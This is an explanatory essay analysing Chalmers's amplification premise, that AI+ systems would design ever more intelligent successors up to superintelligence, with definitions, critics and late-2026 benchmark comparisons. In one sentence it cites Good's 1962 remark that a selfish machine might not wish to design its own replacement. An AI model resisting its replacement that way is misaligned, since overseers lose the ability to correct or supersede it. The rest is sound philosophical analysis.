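# The amplification premise: the argument that AI will build ever more intelligent AI, from AI to AI+ to AI++

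## The argument that machines will build more intelligent machines

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the intelligence of machines, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one until the latest are far beyond any human being. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea around 1960, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned it into an argument with numbered premises. The last is the amplification premise, which states that if there are machines more intelligent than every human, there will be machines vastly more intelligent than every human. This premise contains most of what distinguishes an intelligence explosion, but it makes little sense without the two before it, in which Chalmers claims that the machine that starts the process will exist.

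### Good's reasoning

Good (1959) had already written, in the technical report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962) gave a fuller version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The main difficulty, he wrote, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one at the level of the baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

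The most widely quoted version of the argument is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Human intelligence would then fall far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make. Quotations often omit the proviso at the end of Good's sentence, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

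Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the small gap between designing "better machines than people can design" and designing "better machines than itself". If a machine is better than humans at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than the most intelligent machine humans can design. Humans designed this first machine, so it is no more intelligent than the best they can design, and it can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. By similar reasoning its successor can do the same, and if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

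The step made "by similar reasoning" requires a further assumption. Under Good's definition, the first machine beats humans at every intellectual activity, including design. But the definition compares the machine only with humans, so it leaves open whether the second, more intelligent machine is also a better designer than the first. The argument has to assume that greater intelligence continues to bring greater skill at design throughout the sequence, and that assumption needs its own defence.

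Chalmers calls the process the singularity, a word the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. The name better suits a more extreme scenario. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and the same holds for every successor. The second machine then does its two years' work in one calendar year and the third in six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out. The amplification premise does not require infinitely many generations or doubling speeds. Intelligence and speed explosions are logically independent, and Chalmers does not count a machine as more intelligent merely because it runs faster.

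### The three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Absent defeaters, human-level AI will exist before long.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
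3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

He names the premises the equivalence premise, the extension premise and the amplification premise. With the premises laid out this way, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which one is false.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it still means roughly within centuries, but allows an extra century or so. Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he put the chance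 of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the move from AI+ to AI++, but kept to "within decades".

Even these loose time limits matter to the argument. The economist Robin Hanson objected that its conclusion is too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores (about three points a decade, known as the Flynn effect) and accumulating culture would eventually produce superintelligence without help from machines. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but it falls far short of the distance from a mouse to a human. He thought economic and cultural growth might be more powerful, but saw no reason to expect it to cover that distance within centuries either.

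Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with "absent defeaters", and he defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. If the term covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivially true, since it would say only that there will be superintelligence unless there isn't. Under his narrower definition, defeaters include a nuclear war that sets technology back, a decision to ban the research, and a lack of interest in building a successor. Good had noticed a case of the last in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

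The definition of a defeater does not cover the lack of a capacity. If intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level, or if AI+ systems cannot design anything better than themselves, then the amplification premise is false, and so is the conclusion unless superintelligence arrives by some other route. So the argument could be wrong even with its exception for defeaters. Chalmers admits that the line is sometimes blurry, because a shortage of energy or money can be described either as keeping a system from using its capacity or as a reason to say it never had the capacity. He thinks this matters little for his purposes, but it matters somewhat for forecasting, because the more shortages count as defeaters, the less we can learn from the conclusion about what will actually happen.

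### Reaching the human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is based on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce the approximate patterns of its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that if we do, there will be human-level AI. By "machine" he means only a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, as every other organ appears to be.

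Philosophers have attacked each of these steps. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational system could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but he also gives a shorter reply, that they don't rule out human-level AI because it need not be a conventional computer. Penrose, for instance, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If he is right, engineers could still build an artificial system that uses the same processes. This reply does not answer a strong form of dualism, on which something nonphysical steers the brain and nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers has sympathy for some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

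John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind and no real intelligence. Chalmers sets this objection aside by stipulating that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means the physical outputs that a system produces. Alan Turing had similarly judged whether computers can think by whether they can answer questions over a teleprinter as a human would, as Good recalled in 1962. The stipulation weakens the argument very little, because a system that produces the outputs of a superintelligence, including the designs of further systems, will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. Doubts about machine consciousness therefore do not affect any of the three premises, but the stipulation does not answer doubts about whether a machine can match human behaviour.

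Several of Chalmers's critics raised doubts of that second kind. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that a simulated brain would lack understanding, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that it would lack a body and surroundings. Chalmers replied that engineers can give an AI system a robotic body, or simulate the environment along with the brain. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed, and Chalmers answered with a rough schedule. He estimated that we should be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. Another century should capture whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third should cover the body and environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The full schedule runs to nearly three centuries,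 which still counts as "within centuries".

The other argument for the equivalence premise starts from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic could object that evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck. Chalmers therefore restates the starting point as the claim that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which anyone making that objection must explicitly deny.

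The possibility that intelligence evolved by luck is harder to dismiss than Chalmers first allowed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed to an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a vast number, anyone who asks how hard it was will be living on a planet where it happened. Its evolution here is therefore weak evidence that it was easy or that we could repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom defended part of the evolutionary argument, for example by citing the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses, which the selection effect does not explain away. Chalmers broadly agreed, but concluded that the case should rest mainly on emulation and only secondarily on evolution.

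### From human level to AI+

For the extension premise Chalmers relies on the idea of an extendible method, meaning a way of making intelligent systems that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent ones. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, then soon afterwards we will be able to extend the method, and the result will be AI+. Chalmers holds that given the definition only one claim here is open to question, namely that the method which produces human-level AI will be extendible. (That is slightly generous. Human-level AI starts at the average human and AI+ starts above the most intelligent one, so the easy improvement has to be large enough to cover that distance.)

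Biological reproduction is the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce cleverer children. Plain brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain still has the same intelligence as the original. Ordinary programming looks much more promising, since almost every program written so far has proved improvable. With machine learning, researchers can improve the learning algorithm and let the system learn for longer. With artificial evolution, in which programs vary and a selection process keeps the better ones, they can improve the algorithm and run it for more generations.

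This makes the two premises harder to connect. Chalmers ended up trusting the emulation argument most for human-level AI, but emulation is the artificial method that fits the extension premise worst. He answers that emulation would soon lead to an extendible method. Emulated brains on fast hardware could do the research more quickly than we can, and scientists could modify the emulations or use them to learn how thinking works. He also expects that if human-level AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process can produce it. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from the emulation argument, so a reader who accepts the equivalence premise only because brains can be copied still needs a reason to accept the extension premise.

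An opponent could also say that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, that we are on a local peak with no easy path upwards, or that we can create intelligence up to exactly our own level and no further. Chalmers sees little reason to believe any of these, since each would be quite a coincidence.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that "small finite extendibility is enough" for the extension premise, since people need only improve their method a little to get a system more intelligent than the best human. The amplification premise requires each new system to create a more intelligent one, for as many rounds as it takes to reach AI++. Extendible methods play no part in Chalmers's case for this premise. He expects the systems to find new methods as they become more intelligent, rather than rely on one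 method throughout, so the case for amplification depends on what greater intelligence enables a designer to do.

### The symposium of 2012

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called Chalmers's article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. It remains a standard reference. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites it as an influential defence, alongside later sceptics, including David Thorstad, who find the premises about accelerating growth or the practical gains from intelligence undersupported. The article's fullest early test came in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published it and then filled two special issues with invited and submitted commentaries. Awret, the guest editor, recounts in his *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers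 agreed on the project after a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010.

The 26 commentaries came from a mixed group, with philosophers and AI researchers the most numerous. Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and another eleven or so that leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. He counted three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholly sceptical, and left one unclassified, by the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. These counts shouldn't be read as a poll of expert opinion, because the contributors were interested enough in the subject to write about it and Chalmers was classifying responses to his own paper.

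Chalmers found that only three of the seven complete sceptics, Selmer Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged with his arguments in detail. Bringsjord, a philosopher, argued from the theory of computation that a system with the power of an ordinary computer can never create one with more than that power, so a chain that starts from ordinary AI systems can never reach AI++. Chalmers replied that intelligence is different from computational power in this sense. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then so are the brains of mice and apes, and Einstein's too, so systems in the same computational class can differ widely in intelligence. Bringsjord's argument does not show that humans are near the top of that range.

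Greenfield, Heylighen and Plotnitsky mostly criticized the equivalence premise, and the amplification premise received less criticism. McDermott doubted that the gains would continue. According to Awret's summary, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander suggested that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the link between a system's intelligence and the intelligence of the systems it can design, because he suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on that link.

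## What AI, AI+ and AI++ mean

The amplification premise goes from AI+ to AI++, so how much it claims depends on how far apart those two levels are. In 2009 Chalmers gave a talk on the argument at the City University of New York, and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci came away none the wiser. He complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking, that Chalmers had consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, which he called "a pretty grave sin" in a philosophy talk. He added that telling the levels apart would require a quantitative measure of intelligence, which is notoriously hard to find. (One reader replied in the comments, with a link to a recording, that Chalmers does define the terms.)

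Chalmers defines AI, AI+ and AI++ in three sentences of the 2010 paper. He also defines a defeater narrowly, which answers Pigliucci's further complaint that "absent defeaters" made the whole argument empty. For most of the argument, he simply assumes that some measure assigns every system an intelligence value, though he later restates the argument without that assumption.

### Three yardsticks

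Chalmers defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as the average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These are minimum requirements, so an AI++ system is also AI+, and an AI+ system is also AI.

The threshold for AI is fairly low. If "average" means the median, half of humanity meets it, and a system could meet it while being much worse at engineering than a typical engineer. The threshold for AI+ is set by one person, the most intelligent human, so a system more intelligent than all but a dozen people would still be only AI.

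To apply these two definitions, we only need to rank systems against people. For AI++, we also need a way to measure gaps in intelligence, because its definition requires one gap to be at least as large as another. Suppose, for illustration, that the most intelligent human scores 100 and a mouse scores 1. If we measure the gap as a difference, it is 99 points, and AI++ begins at 199, about twice the human's score. If we measure it as a ratio, the human scores 100 times as high as the mouse, and AI++ begins at 10,000, which is 100 times the human's score.

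Chalmers does not choose between these readings when he defines the level, and he introduces the mouse with the word "say", so he probably didn't intend an exact boundary. Later in the paper he suggests, as an example, that AI++ might require a hundred times human intelligence. But the choice makes a large difference to the premise, because a critic could accept that AI+ systems will produce something twice as intelligent as any human and still doubt that they will ever produce something a hundred times as intelligent.

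### Who counts as human, and what counts as artificial

Chalmers measures AI+ against current human standards, so the bar stays the same even if humans become more intelligent. For example, if surgeons learned to implant chips that made people far more intelligent, the recipients would still be human. Without a fixed baseline, an AI would have to surpass the most intelligent of them to count as AI+.

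Chalmers also stipulates that a system counts as artificial if its cognitive machinery has nonbiological parts, where "biological" roughly means based on DNA. A person with good enough brain implants would therefore be AI+. He leaves open how to classify a child whom genetic engineers had made more intelligent than anyone now living, since all of her parts would be biological. She might still start an intelligence explosion by finding further enhancements that we could not. Chalmers suspects that any series of enhanced brains would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose other limits.

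His stipulation also covers "technologically extended minds". The term refers to his 1998 proposal with the philosopher Andy Clark that the tools a person thinks with can be part of that person's mind. On a generous reading, a mathematician and the AI system she works with could together count as one artificial system, and perhaps as AI+. But people in 2010 already had notebooks, libraries and search engines, and Chalmers doesn't say whether the most intelligent human may use them in the comparison. This could easily decide whether something is AI+, though it hardly matters for AI++ because the gap between AI++ and human intelligence is so large.

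Chalmers excludes mere speed but measures intelligence by behaviour, which is slightly awkward because a faster system will do better on any test with a time limit. To leave speed out of the comparison, a tester would have to give each system unlimited time.

Hanson's objection that ordinary growth will take humanity to the level of AI++ also depends on the fixed baseline. If the baseline rose as people became more intelligent, they could never outgrow it. Chalmers's reply, that another 90 IQ points would take people to AI+ at best, seems about right. A score of 190 by today's norms is six standard deviations above the mean, which in theory only about eight people in the world would reach. So after three centuries of such growth, the average person would match the top of the present range, and many people would exceed it.

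However, IQ cannot measure how much further AI++ is. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so no number of points corresponds to the gap between a human and a mouse. The reply shows that scores are rising slowly, but not how much distance remains.

Hanson's other source of growth, culture, is harder to assess with these definitions. Chalmers reports Hanson's observation that culture and economic growth have already produced a gain as large as the gap between mice and humans, over about 100,000 years. A repeat within three centuries would have to be over 300 times as fast. But Hanson is describing a gain in what he and Chalmers treat as the intelligence of a community, while Chalmers's levels compare a system with an individual. Someone could agree with Hanson that a future civilisation will be as far beyond ours as we are beyond mice, but deny that any member of it will be superintelligent.

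### How other people draw the lines

Good's ultraintelligent machine is a more demanding idea than AI+, because it must be far ahead of people at *everything*. An AI+ system only needs a higher overall level of intelligence than the most intelligent human, so it could be slightly ahead overall and still be worse at some things, including designing machines. Good's definition rules that out, but Chalmers needs a separate reason to think that an AI+ system designs machines better than people do. His lower starting point makes the earlier premises easier to accept and the amplification premise harder to accept, since amplification has to start from a system that may be only marginally better than the best human.

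In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly more intelligent. Chalmers's AI++ corresponds to quality superintelligence. He stipulates that gains in speed alone don't count, and he doesn't mention collectives in his definitions. Bostrom thought the distinction might not matter much in the long run, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others. If so, a system that doesn't meet Chalmers's definition of AI++ might still build one that does.

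Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a finer scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people. The scale grades performance separately from generality. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each grade has a narrow version, for a single task or a limited set, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks.

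Morris and colleagues at DeepMind compare systems with skilled adults, so their "competent" level is harder to reach than Chalmers's AI. Their highest level, "artificial superintelligence", is a system that outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks, which is roughly what Chalmers means by AI+. They have no level for anything like the human-to-mouse gap. Someone who reads that superintelligence is close therefore needs to know which definition the writer is using, because by their definition the amplification premise starts from superintelligence.

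### Hard cases

Suppose a system is better than every mathematician at mathematics but below average at ordinary tasks. A similar case came under dispute in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the result as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and found the steps valid.

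Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, yet there were still no fully autonomous cars, and no robots that come close to what an untrained 8-year-old can do. Other users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars with superhuman records already carry passengers. But LeCun's examples suit the purpose because they test the system against ordinary people. In Chalmers's terms, Musk was claiming that the system was AI++, while LeCun did not think it had reached AI.

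The proof does not clearly show that a machine can beat every mathematician. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose the promising approach himself, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, quote him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". On the same day, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking that draft, and if it is correct, at least one human could solve the problem too.

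Even a clear example of superhuman mathematical ability would be hard to classify. Good's definition excludes the system because it doesn't surpass humans at everything. Morris and colleagues would grade it superhuman within mathematics and much lower as a general system. Under Chalmers's definitions, it could be AI+ or not even AI, depending on how much weight the measure of intelligence gives to mathematics relative to ordinary tasks, and he doesn't specify the weights. For the amplification premise, the classification matters less than whether the system is good at designing AI systems. Understanding AI notes that the mathematics needed to improve AI models resembles what went into the proof, but that the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

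Chalmers's definitions don't settle whether a million copies of an average mind count as one system. Each copy is AI but not AI+. Together they could do far more than any individual at work that divides easily, such as reading a million documents. They would do much worse at work that depends on one difficult insight, because if one copy cannot have the insight, the others probably can't either. If the group does count as a system, comparing it with one person seems unfair, since people also work in groups, and a large human organisation would be the natural comparison. In the 2010 paper, Chalmers mentions a "population explosion", a rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers, which he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion.

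Chalmers was less strict about what counts as AI++ in 2012. McDermott had doubted that AI++ was possible, and Chalmers answered that greater speed and numbers might produce something very close to it even if nobody could improve the underlying algorithms. He imagined a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, which is about 158 million times as fast. He put such a being many levels beyond us, "if not human:mouse, than at least human:dog".

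By the 2010 rule, that is too generous. Only the speed and the number of workers have changed, so the being should be no more intelligent than the original team, however much it produces. Hutter had pointed out that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and Chalmers agreed, citing this example. He suggested that we can distinguish faster processing from better algorithms reasonably well, and then stipulate which of them counts as greater intelligence. That is a sensible way to handle the terminology, but a failure to reach AI++ might then be less reassuring than it sounds, because a system could fall short of the definition and still do more work than any scientific institution on Earth.

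### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI; his own verdict is "proto-AGI". Australian specialists disputed the company's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The disagreement is partly about the word itself. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that the meaning of "AGI" has shifted since only technical papers used the term.

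The best evidence from the launch came from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on tasks that people find manageable. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

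ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games and calculated, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. Under the more helpful setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Beating this median is close to Chalmers's standard for AI, but somewhat harder, because the median excludes everyone who failed the level. The result doesn't show whether Astra is AI+, which would require beating the best player.

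The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

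Newer models have since scored at or near the maximum on the test. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The page doesn't name the setup, but it lists the original GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these figures should be compared with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%. The page also shows how poorly scores on one test predict scores on another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 2.55% on the third.

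People who have used the newest models at length describe similar unevenness. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Noam Brown of OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and agrees that the model is highly intelligent, but finds it very low in wisdom and says it has great difficulty working out what its user wants.

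The strongest systems of late 2026 therefore probably meet Chalmers's definition of AI, if the measure of intelligence covers only intellectual work at a computer. Mollick compares systems with most human experts, and a system that almost meets that standard should be comfortably above the average human on the same tasks. If the measure also covers driving, housework and dealing with other people, LeCun's examples are evidence against calling the systems AI even in Chalmers's sense. None of them has a good claim to be AI+, which requires more than superiority in some domains. Apart from Musk's announcement, there is no sign of anything like the human-to-mouse gap that defines AI++.

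Even the modest verdict comes much earlier than Chalmers expected in 2010, when he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. In March 2019, in a public conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers still said that human-level general intelligence was "not happening in the next twenty years" and that superintelligence would not come in fifty. If the systems of 2026 do count as AI, the first premise of his 2010 argument came true within 16 years, though he had allowed centuries for it.

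## The amplification argument, step by step

The amplification premise starts from an AI+, and no system of late 2026 has a good claim to be one. Chalmers argues for the premise by supposing that an AI+ exists and working out what should happen next. He follows Good's reasoning but sets it out as a chain of numbered systems.

He calls the first AI+ AI_1 and its maker AI_0, whether the maker is human or artificial. He writes δ (the Greek letter delta) for the difference in intelligence between the two, and counts one system as "significantly more intelligent" than another if the gap between them is at least δ. AI_2 is then a system that AI_1 creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI_1. AI_3 is related to AI_2 in the same way, and so on. (Strictly, his definition of the later systems starts at n > 1 and so skips AI_2, but his premises start at n > 0, which is clearly what he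 means.) The argument runs:

- (i) If there is AI+, there is an AI_1.
- (ii) For every n above 0, if there is an AI_n, then absent defeaters there will be an AI_(n+1).
- (iii) If there is an AI_n for every n, there will be AI++.
- (iv) Therefore, if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

If there are any AI+ systems, one of them came first, so Chalmers treats premise (i) as true by definition. That is right if the creator is a single person, or a machine below the level of AI+, because AI_1 must then be more intelligent than AI_0. It is less obvious if the creator is a company with thousands of engineers, because AI_1 might be more intelligent than any one of them and still be a worse designer than all of them together. If the border of AI+ is vague, Chalmers allows AI_1 to be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. We could make the same allowance here, but no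 definition guarantees that there is an AI+ more intelligent than the whole company.

### From one system to the next

Premise (ii) rests on three claims:

- (a) AI_(n−1) created AI_n, and AI_n is the more intelligent of the two.
- (b) If there is an AI_n, then absent defeaters it will use its capacities to create intelligent systems.
- (c) If AI_n is significantly more intelligent than AI_(n−1), it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AI_(n−1) can create.

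Only claim (c) could turn out to be false. Claim (a) follows from how Chalmers numbers the systems, and claim (b) follows from his definition of a defeater, which covers anything that keeps a system from using such a capacity.

The gap between AI_0 and AI_1 is δ by stipulation, so AI_1 is significantly more intelligent than AI_0. By (c), AI_1 can therefore create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AI_0 can create. Since AI_0 created AI_1, AI_1 can create a system significantly more intelligent than itself. By (b), absent defeaters, it will do so, and the result is AI_2.

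Suppose AI_0 scores 100 on some measure of intelligence and AI_1 scores 110, and count a gain as significant if it is at least 10%. AI_0's design capacity, meaning the score of the best system it can create, is at least 110. By (c), AI_1's design capacity is at least 10% higher, so it is at least 121. If AI_0 could instead have built a system that scores 120, then AI_1 can build one that scores at least 132.

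Repeating the derivation with AI_1 as the maker and AI_2 as the new designer gives AI_3. The same reasoning applies to any two neighbouring systems, so Chalmers can state premise (ii) for every n. The rest follows by mathematical induction, because if the first item in a series exists and each item's existence guarantees the next, then every item exists.

The derivation doesn't depend on where the human level is, either. Chalmers points out that a system far below us could start the same process if it could improve itself or design something significantly better. His example is the Gödel machine, AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a self-improving program, which nobody had implemented by 2010. Humans seemed to him the clearest case of a system able to start the process, and he thought it unclear whether anything less intelligent could.

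The same derivation works for subjects unrelated to machines. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that what is true of designing artificial systems may also be true of teaching people, and Chalmers turned the remark into a possible parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

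This conclusion seems absurd, but the argument has the same logic as the original. Its weak point is the counterpart of claim (c), that a better teacher can always train correspondingly better teachers. Chalmers doubts this because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and because the brain's limits may bring diminishing returns. He also doubts that we can train a superteacher at all. A defender of the original argument can reply that designing AI is different, but would need evidence about design to support that reply.

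Chalmers considers claim (c) the argument's most crucial assumption. He describes it as a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in design capacity. Thorstad (2024) finds the case for this thesis not particularly strong, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper.

### An endless list of conditionals

Premise (ii), written out in full, is an endless list of claims: if there is an AI_1 there will be an AI_2, if there is an AI_2 there will be an AI_3, and so on. Nobody has to defend these one by one, because the premise is a single general claim, and anyone who establishes (c) has established every item on the list. We know in the same way that adding one to a whole number always gives a larger number, without checking each case.

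This is not a vicious regress either. An endless chain of reasons is vicious when each reason needs support from the next, because then no reason is ever supported. Here, each system depends only on the systems before it, and the argument starts by supposing that AI_1 exists.

The endless chain is a bigger problem for premise (iii), which applies only if there is an AI_n for *every* n. If energy is finite, there probably isn't. If the chain stopped at AI_1000 because the available energy ran out, premise (iii), read literally, would not apply, even if AI_1000 were far beyond AI++.

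Chalmers's remedy is to consider only the first k systems, where k is large enough that k increases of δ produce superintelligence. For example, k might be 100. The argument then doesn't need induction, because we could write out every step. It is also easier to defend, because claim (c) has to hold only over that range and for one value of δ.

He offers a further restriction for people who doubt that (c) holds for every possible kind of system. It is enough that we can produce an AI+ with some property φ, such as a certain architecture, and that any system in the chain with φ can produce a significantly more intelligent one that also has φ. If AI_5 can only improve on itself by building a system without φ, the restricted argument stops at AI_5, even if that successor is very intelligent.

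### Forty-nine steps of 10%

If every system is δ times as intelligent as its maker, then s steps multiply intelligence by δ to the power s. To find how many steps give a hundredfold increase, Chalmers takes the logarithm of 100 to the base δ. For gains of 10%, δ is 1.1 and the answer is 48.3, so 48 steps fall just short (a factor of about 97) and 49 are enough (about 107). Starting from AI_1, 49 steps lead to AI_50. Since AI_1 is already more intelligent than every human, AI_50 is more than a hundred times as intelligent as any human, which would make it AI++ by Chalmers's example threshold. With his limit of 100 steps, gains of about 4.7% per step would be enough.

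The value of δ depends on how intelligent the first AI+ turns out to be. If AI_1 is only 1% more intelligent than its maker, a hundredfold increase takes 463 steps, although each step then requires a smaller improvement.

In these figures, δ is a ratio. Chalmers first introduces it as a difference and later suggests the ratio to answer an objection to premise (iii), that increases by δ, however many, might not add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++.

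Suppose δ is a difference of 10 points, and AI_1 scores 110 as before. Equal steps eventually reach any score, and the chain reaches a hundred times AI_1's score, 11,000, after 1,089 steps instead of 49. But 10 points is a 9% improvement on AI_1 and less than a 0.1% improvement on the last designer in the chain. The last few hundred systems would each count as significantly more intelligent than their makers despite being hardly any better. And unless the measure is very good, we have no reason to think that 10 points represents the same amount of intelligence at 110 as at 10,990. If it represents less and less as scores rise, all 1,089 steps might not add up to anything we would call superintelligence.

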